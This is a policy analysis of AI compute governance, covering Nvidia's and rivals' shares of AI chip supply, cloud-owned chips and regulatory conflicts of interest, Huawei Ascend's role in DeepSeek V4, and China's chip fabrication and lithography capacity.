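The figures of over 80 per cent and 28 per cent for Nvidia's share measure different things, so they do not show a fall from one to the other. The earlier figure, which Exame gives as 83 per cent, is Nvidia's share of revenue from AI chips. The later one is its share of planned electrical capacity at a handful of customers. Nvidia could have 28 per cent of these deals and still take most of the industry's revenue. Gigawatts also do not measure computing power, because chips differ in how much work they do per watt.

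The new figure also depends on a few large promises. AMD's 8 gigawatts match the sum of two agreements, 6 gigawatts for OpenAI and up to 2 for Anthropic. Broadcom's 10 gigawatts match a project that OpenAI is planning, according to 莊. If that project fell through and nothing replaced it, Nvidia's share would rise from 28 to 36 per cent. Cembalest's own revision moved the figure by eleven points within about a week, so the result depends heavily on which announcements are included and how.

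The deals are still evidence of where leading developers intend to get their next chips. The index for announced capacity is about 2,060, and a rule would have to bind five suppliers to cover 90 per cent of that capacity. That is more than today's two or three, but all five are headquartered in the United States. If developers carry out these plans, the government will have to deal with more companies but won't need to persuade any additional jurisdiction.

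### Chip designers that are also clouds

Nvidia sells its accelerators, often through server makers, and buyers may resell them. Google and Amazon have instead installed most of their chips in data centres they control, using some themselves and renting out the rest. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud division in 2025, partly to run Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips.

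Several controls become simpler or unnecessary for a chip that never leaves its designer's data centre. The designer already knows where the chip is, nobody can resell it to a smuggler, and a foreign customer can use it only through an account that the company can close. However, export rules on chip sales don't apply, because the chip is never sold. Controls on renting matter instead, so regulators have to rely more on customer checks as TPUs and Trainiums take a larger share of supply.

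Regulators can also oversee large sites directly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at a single campus in Indiana by the end of 2025. These chips had the computing power of 470,000 H100s, roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated total. Inspectors with access to that campus and Amazon's records could learn a lot about one of the world's leading developers.

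The growth of in-house chips has also helped concentrate ownership. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most, because of its TPUs. A rule aimed at owners could reach most of the world's AI compute through these five American companies. It would reach less compute than a rule that bound Nvidia, Google and Amazon as chip designers, because the remaining 29 per cent belongs to many other owners, some of them in China.

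Amazon and Google, which rent out access to their own chips, have begun selling them to other companies as well, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. Amazon's chief executive says its chip operation would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate business. Epoch AI expects Broadcom to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic. Once a TPU is sold and installed in another company's building, Google no longer automatically knows where it is, and regulators face the same tracking problem as with Nvidia's chips.

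Such sales also make it unclear which company a rule on "the designer" would bind. Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom handles the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. A regulator could get sales records from Broadcom, but a requirement to build a new function into the chip would probably have to bind both companies. If a rule bound Broadcom for both its custom chips and Google's TPUs, the number of firms needed to reach 90 per cent in Cembalest's table would fall from five to four.

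### Conflicts of interest and the loss of a dominant vendor

A few large American companies are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones because they can afford compliance staff, and US courts and agencies can reach them. A cloud provider that also designs chips can combine its knowledge of the hardware with its records of who uses it.

The same companies have conflicts of interest as supervisors. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. If a rule required Google to examine its customers' large training runs, Google would learn when a rival was training a new model and how large the run was. If Google refused service on safety grounds, the rival could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Letting regulators decide who gets access, as Sastry and colleagues prefer, would address that suspicion. Customers could also send sensitive reports straight to a government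 agency.

That arrangement still leaves a gap when the cloud provider and the developer are the same company. When DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips in Google's data centres, Google has no outside customer to check. Rules for this case have to require the developer itself to report or to let in independent inspectors.

Nvidia also has a financial interest in at least one of its customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal* describes an agreement under which Anthropic rents computing power from Lambda, a smaller cloud company. Nvidia sold Lambda the chips, has invested in Lambda and holds the lease on the data centre. If regulators asked Nvidia to cut off a customer like Lambda, complying would damage Nvidia's own investment.

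Nvidia's financial ties to buyers give it power over them, which a regulator might use. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the scale of its backing for smaller cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing information about their* reports that even Nvidia's largest customers gave its then chief executive advance notice of news about their own chips because they feared losing supply. This power lets Nvidia impose conditions that no law requires. It now refuses to sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

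The condition is less effective if the buyer can switch to another supplier. AMD also sells many chips to Asian cloud companies that serve China's large technology firms, according to Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria, Nvidia, AMD & the Broader Market Offer a Harsh*. For now, scarcity limits switching because AMD may not have enough chips to sell, but this limit will weaken as AMD's output grows.

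Losing a dominant vendor would be a limited loss, because its cooperation was always voluntary. Nvidia used to publish the share of its revenue that it billed to addresses in Singapore, which rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after US export controls took effect, but it stopped in July 2025. When Nvidia introduced its new sales condition, it warned buyers about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would restrict Chinese companies' use of US chips in overseas data centres. NDTV Profit reports that the bill has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. If the prospect of prosecution changed Nvidia's terms, a law that applied equally to AMD, Google and Amazon should change theirs too, regardless of any one company's market share.

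## Frontier models on Chinese accelerators

The US government can regulate Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but it cannot make Huawei add a tracking function to its chips or refuse a Chinese customer. If Chinese developers can train and run their best models on Huawei's accelerators, controls that depend on American chip designers will not cover those models. Huawei supplies only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power, but that may be enough for a few developers to train and run such models.

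Evidence about what Chinese accelerators can do comes from engineering papers, press reports, and announcements by companies and governments with a stake in the answer. Some of these sources deserve much more trust than others.

### Huawei's chips and CANN

Most of the recent training claims concern the Ascend 910C, which combines two silicon dies in one package with 128 gigabytes of memory. Some engineers count each die as a separate accelerator with 64 gigabytes, so chip counts for the 910C can differ by a factor of two. By its specifications, the 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100, but in earlier DeepSeek tests it reached roughly 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

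Shan and colleagues describe two versions of the newer Ascend 950 that use the same silicon but different memory. The cheaper 950PR is for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, while the 950DT has faster memory for generating answers and for training. The 950 also has a separate engine for exchanging data with other chips, so its arithmetic units can keep calculating during transfers.

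Huawei began publishing the source code of CANN in August 2025 to attract developers. Shan and colleagues think the company's strategy is to have the kernels, number formats and serving software ready when a Chinese developer releases a new model. This is a narrower goal than matching CUDA, which also has to suit researchers trying designs that nobody has written kernels for.

### Training claims before V4

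Chinese organisations claimed to have trained large models on domestic chips well before 2026. State-owned China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained two language models on such chips, one of them with a trillion parameters (Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*). Huawei later trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, entirely on its Ascend chips. AIWalker's *Huawei Pangu Ultra* reports that the model achieved better benchmark results than Meta's Llama 405B and DeepSeek's R1.

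Neither case provides much evidence about ordinary developers. Huawei could call on the engineers who designed the chips, and a state-owned company may use domestic hardware for political reasons even if it costs more.

Press reports in August 2025 said that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend only for inference. This account comes from the press, not from DeepSeek, but engineers working on smaller ports have also found training harder to move than inference.

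In January 2026 Zhipu, a developer now called Z.ai outside China, released GLM-Image, which was trained entirely on Ascend chips, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). An image model is a weaker test than a frontier language model, which usually takes far more compute to train.

A month later, several websites said the same of GLM-5, Zhipu's language model with 744 billion parameters. That would have been a much bigger achievement, but the evidence for it is poor. The Machine Herald (2026), whose byline names an AI model, took the claim from two other websites and noted that it needed independent confirmation. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute about training on Ascend chips, provides some evidence against the claim, because it cites the GLM-5 team's work as an example of post-training tied to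 CUDA or TPU systems. Researchers writing about Ascend training had good reason to mention a large success on those chips if they knew of one.

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that Zhipu was the only notable developer whose training documents disclose the use of Ascend. Their finding is about the company as a whole, so it does not establish whether GLM-5 was trained on Ascend.

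### How V4 and Huawei's software fit together

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. The company estimates in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that Pro is about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

Both versions are mixture-of-experts models. Most layers of Pro contain 384 small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to only six of them, plus one that every token uses. Pro therefore uses 49 billion of its parameters for any one token. This reduces arithmetic but adds communication, because the experts sit on different accelerators, which have to send each token's data to its experts and the results back.

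DeepSeek reduced the waiting by handling the experts in waves. While the chips calculate one wave, the tokens for the next wave arrive and the finished results leave. The traffic costs no extra time if the calculation lasts at least as long as the transfer. DeepSeek's engineers worked out how fast the connections have to be:

- An expert multiplies each token by three matrices. If the token is a list of h numbers and the expert is d numbers wide, this takes 6hd operations.
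- Sending the token in an 8-bit format takes h bytes and returning the result in a 16-bit format takes 2h, which makes 3h bytes in all.
- Dividing the two gives 6hd / 3h = 2d operations per byte. In Pro, d is 3,072, so the expert performs 6,144 operations for every byte that the network carries.

A chip with a peak of 750 trillion operations a second, roughly that of the 910C, would need a connection of about 122 gigabytes a second. A faster connection would add little for this part of the work.

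DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as in strong versions without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast in work where short delays matter most. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), published on the Chinese city website eHangzhou, presented this joint testing as a break with the industry's reliance on CUDA. But DeepSeek published only the CUDA version, and it checks kernels written in TileLang, a newer programming language, against hand-written CUDA versions.

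V4 also needs less memory and computation for long conversations. With a million tokens of context, Pro stores 10 per cent as much data about the earlier text as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and needs 27 per cent as many operations for each new token. Shan and colleagues say that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend. Lower demands on memory and connections suit Huawei's chips, but they also save money on Nvidia's, and DeepSeek gives the cost of long contexts as its reason for the design. The documents show that DeepSeek took Ascend into account, but not that it would have built a different model for Nvidia alone.

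Huawei adapted its own software to V4. The model's attention method processes only selected parts of a long text, so the system must assign those parts to cores before each step. On Nvidia chips, the computer that controls the accelerator often does this planning. Huawei moved it to a small general-purpose processor on the accelerator, which avoids sending data back and forth. Its engineers also scheduled independent operations to run at the same time. For example, the expert that every token uses runs alongside the experts selected for each token.

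### Day-0 support on Chinese chips

When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 around the turn of 2025, Nvidia's CUDA was the only software platform that worked with them on the first day. Shan and colleagues found that both CUDA and Huawei's CANN worked with V4 on the day of its release, about fifteen months after R1. DeepSeek also ran part of its public service on Huawei chips from that day.

TrendForce, a market research firm, counts more successes. It says that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, also had V4 running on release day and published its code, and that this was the first time domestic chips had reached this point together. The two counts differ mainly in how well they required the software to work. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang serving engine, listed AMD among the hardware it supported at launch, although AMD's MI355X was barely usable that day. Such a listing is therefore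 weak evidence that a chip can serve many customers.

The evidence for Huawei is better. Shan and colleagues examined a recording of Flash running on the 950DT, spread over 16 processors, and found well-organised software that handled calculation and communication at the same time. They had also measured the chips' speed, but as of June they had not published a comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200. Huawei's own published figures give the time per generation step. V4 can predict several tokens ahead and keep the correct ones, so to get the time per token, a user has to divide Huawei's figure by the number of tokens that a typical step yields, which varies with the kind of text.

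Huawei's chips could therefore run V4 properly, but nobody had shown publicly that they did so at a competitive cost. DeepSeek's low prices are not enough to show this because, as Ríos and colleagues point out, they could reflect cheap chips, savings from close integration or subsidised capacity.

Huawei's early access to DeepSeek's V4 model also helped. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei and DeepSeek worked together closely before the release. First-day support thus depends partly on which chipmakers see a model's design in advance.

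Few customers could have used the newest chips anyway, because they were not yet widely available. The software was ready, but DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would be limited until Huawei shipped large 950PR systems in quantity in the second half of 2026.

### Which chips trained V4

Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek used Huawei's chips in training V4. Huawei made the most specific claim, saying hours after the release that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for part of Flash's training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

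Fortune (2026) went further and wrote that DeepSeek had said it used Ascend processors to train the model. Ríos and colleagues say other press reports describe a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. They found no mention of Ascend training in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports.

In its technical report, DeepSeek gives the amount of text, the batch sizes and the learning rates for both versions, but doesn't name a chip when describing the training set-up. It mentions Ascend when describing a test of its method for handling the model's experts, and those results concern inference. If Fortune based its statement on this passage, it overstated the evidence.

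Other details in the report suggest that much of the computation ran on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek says that it replaced cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, throughout. It describes how its training kernels add up results across "SMs" (streaming multiprocessors), Nvidia's name for the processing units in its GPUs. It also mentions "our GPU cluster" in a passage on post-training, whereas it calls Huawei's chips NPUs. This evidence is not conclusive, and it is compatible with a smaller role for Ascend.

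It is possible to put an upper limit on that role. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use:

- Pro: 6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations
- Flash: 6 × 13 billion parameters × 32 trillion tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

Flash therefore accounts for about a fifth of the computation used to pre-train Flash and Pro. Huawei claims only that its chips did part of Flash's training, and has not said which stage. Even if Ascend chips did all of Flash's pre-training, other chips did roughly four-fifths of the pre-training for the two models, unless Huawei also had a role in Pro that it did not mention.

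### What model documents disclose

DeepSeek's silence is normal in the industry. Ríos and colleagues, most of whom work at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, examined about 4,000 of the site's most-downloaded models as of early May 2026. They used an automated system to search each model's description and any linked paper or code for signs of the training hardware, and a language model to judge cases where the system found only weak signs.

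Of 3,876 models, 1,581 (41 per cent) showed signs of Nvidia hardware, and more than 40 per cent showed no sign of any chip. All other suppliers combined, including Google and Huawei, account for the remaining models, which are fewer than a fifth of the total.

The audit counts models rather than compute, so a small model trained in an afternoon carries as much weight as V4 Pro. The result is therefore a poor measure of how many chips of each kind went into training. The method may also overstate Nvidia's share, because it treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia hardware. A keyword search could misclassify Intern Lumina U2 this way, because its code for Ascend chips still contains CUDA calls.

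The large share without any information is the most important result for regulators, because a government could not learn from published documents how quickly Chinese developers were moving to domestic chips. Some of the information appears only in Chinese-language announcements, according to Ríos and colleagues, and developers can announce successes and keep quiet about failures.

### Post-training V4 Pro on the 910C

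Some months after V4's release, a group including Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions said it had post-trained V4 Pro, updating all of the model's weights, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The claim was released through the Shenzhen municipal government. Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the announcement didn't include benchmarks, the length of the training run or any measure of how efficiently the chips had worked.

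*SLAI T-Rex*, from one of the institutions in that group, reports V4 Pro's utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into the model's own calculations. With publicly available software, V4 Pro reached 11.67 per cent. After the team's changes, it reached 34.22 per cent, nearly three times as much, on the same hardware.

Communication took up 52 per cent of the first version's measured working time. Each die has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers initially had to split individual layers across four dies and repeatedly combine the partial results. They reorganised the model so that the attention layers needed only two dies. They also moved the optimiser's data to the host computers' main memory and fetched it in pieces while the chips were updating other weights.

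Slow connections were one of the reported reasons for R2's failure. The system in Shenzhen links hundreds of Ascend accelerators through a fast network, and traffic between experts made up only 14.5 per cent of its communication time. Most of the rest was spent combining partial results and passing work between groups of chips that handled different layers.

The calculations were also inefficient. The backward kernel for V4's attention method took more time than any other operation, but the relevant arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time. Most of the rest was spent moving data. An AI agent that the team built to write Ascend kernels made this one about 1.2 times as fast. It sped up simpler, badly organised kernels much more, in one case by nearly 12 times.

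The models also improved. The team trained them in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources, first on specialised texts and then on worked examples. Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent. This gain is evidence that the software updated the weights properly, which a completed run alone would not show.

In its long stability test, however, the team trained Flash for only 800 steps, on 128 accelerators, with no failed steps. Each step covered 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so the run processed at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many. The team's methods also did not include reinforcement learning.

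#### Example – Pre-training V4 Pro again (rough arithmetic)

Suppose a developer wanted to repeat V4 Pro's pre-training (about 9.7 × 10^24 operations) on 10,000 accelerators. The table compares the 910C at the two measured levels of utilisation with an H100 at the 30 per cent that Sastry and colleagues assume.

| Accelerator | Utilisation | Useful operations per second | Chip-hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
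| 910C, public software | 11.67% | 0.9 × 10^14 | 31 million | 18 weeks |
| 910C, tuned software | 34.22% | 2.6 × 10^14 | 10 million | 6 weeks |
| H100 | 30% (assumed) | 3.0 × 10^14 | 9 million | 5 weeks |

In theory, better software could cut a training run on Huawei's Ascend 910C from four months to six weeks, which would bring the chip close to Nvidia's H100 in performance.

The comparison favors Huawei. It assumes that 10,000 chips would work as efficiently as the Shenzhen team's smaller system and that none would fail. It also assumes only about half the H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek's training framework uses. Nvidia's newer chips are also much faster than the H100.

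### Pre-training on domestic chips alone

The arithmetic makes a large pre-training run on Ascend chips plausible, and Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, is said to have completed one. Zhao reports in *China trains trillion-parameter AI model on domestic chips, challenging Nvidia's training monopoly* that Meituan pre-trained its trillion-parameter model LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, and identifies the chips as Huawei Ascends.

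This is the most important training claim so far because Meituan does not make the chips, unlike Huawei with Pangu Ultra, and the job was pre-training, unlike the work in Shenzhen. The cluster would also have been large enough, with five times as many chips as in the example above.

But the amount of training can't be calculated from the number of parameters and chips alone, because it also depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, how much text it processed and how long the chips were working. The cost can't be calculated from those two numbers either. A developer might need 50,000 chips because its model is very demanding to train, or because each chip is idle much of the time. Zhao himself writes of an efficiency gap between Chinese chips and Nvidia's. Chow and Chen wrote in April 2026 that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training, and a single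 success at Meituan would not show that this had changed for the others.

To settle the matter, a developer would have to publish the total chip-hours, the number and length of interruptions, and the share of the training run done on domestic chips. Training the same model on Nvidia hardware for comparison would provide better evidence, but few companies would pay to do both.

### Software and supply as barriers

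A leading Chinese developer no longer needs Nvidia's software to put a new model into service. A control that relied on CUDA to keep DeepSeek's models on American chips would have worked on the day R1 came out but failed fifteen months later.

V4 may be a favourable case, because Huawei had early access to the model and a strong interest in a successful launch. A small developer with an unusual design would get less help and might still find Nvidia's chips much easier to use. AI agents that write kernels should reduce Nvidia's advantage, but the Shenzhen team's modest gains on the hardest kernel suggest that the agents have not removed it.

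Training depends on Nvidia more than inference does. Engineers can now fine-tune one of the largest open models on Ascend chips at respectable efficiency. An earlier attempt to pre-train a frontier model on them reportedly failed. A later success is plausible but thinly documented, and no public evidence shows that it can be done at a competitive cost.

High cost alone may not stop a developer with generous investors or state support. Such a developer can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them, if it can get enough. In April 2026, DeepSeek said its problem with serving V4 was that Huawei had not yet shipped enough systems.

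## Chip fabrication and lithography as shared bottlenecks

Huawei can design accelerators without anyone's permission, but making them requires a factory with machines that China cannot yet build in quantity. Nvidia, AMD and Google also depend on other companies' factories, which depend on the same few toolmakers.

### Many designers, one foundry

Having more chip designers does not necessarily mean having more factories. TSMC will make Nvidia's Rubin GPU on its N3P process, according to Epoch AI, and AMD's MI450X stacks a die from TSMC's newer N2 process on an N3P base. Broadcom also orders Google's TPUs from TSMC. At least three of the four large designers outside China therefore rely on TSMC. A developer that switches from Nvidia to AMD changes its software and its supplier, but the new chips still come from TSMC, where they compete with Nvidia's for production capacity.

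A process is a foundry's recipe for one generation of chips. Names such as "3-nanometre" and "7-nanometre" once referred to a real dimension but are now little more than labels. Transistor density is a better way to compare processes. N3P fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre. N+3, the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits 113 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of a Huawei phone chip, describes N+3 as a refinement of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology that does not use EUV light.

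### How older machines print smaller features

A foundry builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film from a master copy called a mask. Chemicals then wash away the parts of the film that the light has changed or, with some films, the parts it has not. Etching tools cut the pattern into the material below, and deposition tools add new material for the next layer.

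Light blurs at small scales, which limits how fine the pattern can be. In a regular pattern of lines and equal gaps, the narrowest line that a machine can print is

width = k × wavelength / aperture

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lenses or mirrors collect. The value of k depends on the technique but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and hold water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with an aperture of 0.33 its limit is about 10 nanometres.

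A foundry without EUV can still print finer patterns by splitting one layer across several exposures. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a new film and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another method, which needs fewer exposures, the foundry coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place.

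Repeated exposure takes more machine time. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, the same lithography machine can process only a third as many wafers for that layer, and each exposure also requires more etching and cleaning. Repeated exposure also lowers yield, the share of dies that work, because the second pattern must align with the first to within a few nanometres and every additional step can introduce defects. If each of 30 extra steps left 99 per cent of dies intact, only 74 per cent would survive all of them. Estimates of SMIC's actual yields are unreliable. A 2025 press article reposted on the forum SemiWiki put the yield of its 5-nanometre-class process at around 30 per cent but did not give the die size, which is needed to interpret the figure.

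### From wafers to working chips

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller dies to get more working chips from SMIC.

#### Example – 10,000 wafers a month (rough arithmetic)

Suppose SMIC gave Huawei 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year. Each wafer is 300 millimetres across. For a wafer of diameter d and dies of area A, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is

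N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

The second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the share of dies without one is

Y = e^(−AD)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size with a phone die of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent, which implies about one defect per 384 square millimetres. The first two rows of the table use that defect rate, and the third assumes that only half of the phone dies work.

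| Accelerator | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per year | Two-die chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 80 | 18% | 1.7 million | 0.85 million |
| 950 | 143 | 35% | 6.1 million | 3.0 million |
| 950, more defects | 143 | 13% | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |

The chip totals ignore losses in packaging.

With the same wafers and defect rate, the smaller die gives Huawei about 3.5 times as many chips and twice the total area of working silicon.

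Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Making them would take about 3,500 wafers a month on the assumptions above, or 9,400 at the higher defect rate. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, similarly estimated that SMIC could make over a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. They consider high-bandwidth memory the tighter limit.

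Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, disagrees. According to 莊, he told investors that the shortage comes mainly from advanced manufacturing and will last from 2026 to 2028. Both views could be right if SMIC's yields are much lower than outsiders assume, or if phone chips and other accelerators take most of its wafers.

### How much SMIC can make

SMIC doesn't publish the capacity of its advanced lines. According to AnySilicon, it reports a total capacity of 1.097 million wafers a month for the second quarter of 2026, but that total includes older processes and is converted into 200-millimetre wafers. The same total is about 490,000 a month in the 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced chips.

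Outside estimates of advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues' figures for SMIC are the highest, though they called them conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites much lower figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, and 莊 cites others from The Wall Street Journal.

| Source | What it counts | Wafers per month | Forecast or target |
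|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nanometres and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| TrendForce | China, 7- and 5-nanometre class | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 within one to two years |
| 莊 | Chinese chipmakers' advanced wafers | About 30,000 in 2025 | Over 500,000 by 2030 |

Some of the difference probably arises because one estimate counts installed capacity and another counts actual output, and a line with new machines may take many months to fill. The estimates also cover different processes and factories. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025, but this includes all processes of 22 nanometres and below. Estimates for the whole country may also include factories outside SMIC. Huawei is equipping its own factories, and Hua Hong, China's second-largest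 foundry, has reportedly started 7-nanometre production and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

The 2030 target deserves scepticism because it would require China to build about as much advanced capacity in five years as SMIC now has for all types of chips.

### Huawei's output and the dies from TSMC

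Estimates of Huawei's accelerator production in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire attributes the lowest figure to the US Commerce Department, which gave it in June 2025 as an estimate for all of China. McGuire also cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, who put the figure at 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI gives 800,000.

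Part of the gap arises because some figures count dies and others count finished chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to a million dies in 2025, which would make only 500,000 chips if all of them went into two-die 910Cs. Estimates for different years also get mixed up. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 completed chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues' September 2025 report gives a similar figure as a forecast for 2026, when they expected Huawei to have used up its foreign memory.

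The largest uncertainty is who made the dies. Patel and colleagues say that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of export controls. McGuire puts the number at nearly 3 million, made in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch calls a shell company.

That stock could have supplied the dies for every Ascend sold in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Together they contain at most about 2.2 million dies. SMIC made some of them, but McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the vast majority or even all. Sales up to 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do. Sales in 2026 are a better test, because the new Ascend 950 depends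 much more on SMIC, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June.

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Huawei accelerators for 2026, in line with what The Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expects. McGuire had assumed one million in his median case and two million in his aggressive case. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand.

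### Output in computing power

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, so Huawei's 1.5 million would be about a quarter as many. In H100 equivalents, however, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei's would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 per cent.

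McGuire arrives at a similar result with different assumptions. In his aggressive case, Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 but only 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's output grows. The research firm Bernstein, cited by 莊, puts China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14 per cent of America's. This figure compares countries rather than two companies' yearly production, and Chinese data centres also contain imported chips.

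The gap limits how many Chinese companies can train and serve frontier models at the same time, but it would not reliably stop a company the government favours. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 equals 88 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each large enough to repeat GPT-4's training.

### China's own lithography machines

China will stop depending on foreign lithography if its own machines become good enough and it can make enough of them. It has made more progress with DUV than with EUV. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that a Chinese manufacturer began limited production of immersion DUV machines in 2026. According to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the goal is five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

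China has a prototype EUV lithography machine but has made no chips with it. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, summarises a Reuters investigation of a Shenzhen laboratory where engineers, including former ASML staff, completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and can generate EUV light. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and from second-hand Nikon and Canon equipment. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Mirrors are one of the main obstacles, because Chinese institutes still cannot make them as accurately as Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML.

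News from October 2026 does not suggest an earlier date. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but did not say when it would be ready, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In the same month, Landau Flint showed a prototype light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company claims that one of its systems produces more than 15 watts and can run continuously for over 100 hours, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Commercial machines need hundreds of watts, and a machine with a 15-watt source would take more than ten times as long to expose each wafer. Staff at the fair estimated that series production of the light source alone was three to five years away.

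A machine that produces a few chips in 2028 or 2030 would not end the dependence at once, because foundries need dozens of machines that run almost without interruption. Analysts cited by 莊 expect China to need at least ten years to catch up with existing EUV technology. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain limited to 5-nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade.

### Rules for toolmakers and foundries

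Governments limit which machines Chinese foundries can buy, and their rules on foundry services stop Chinese designers from using better factories abroad.

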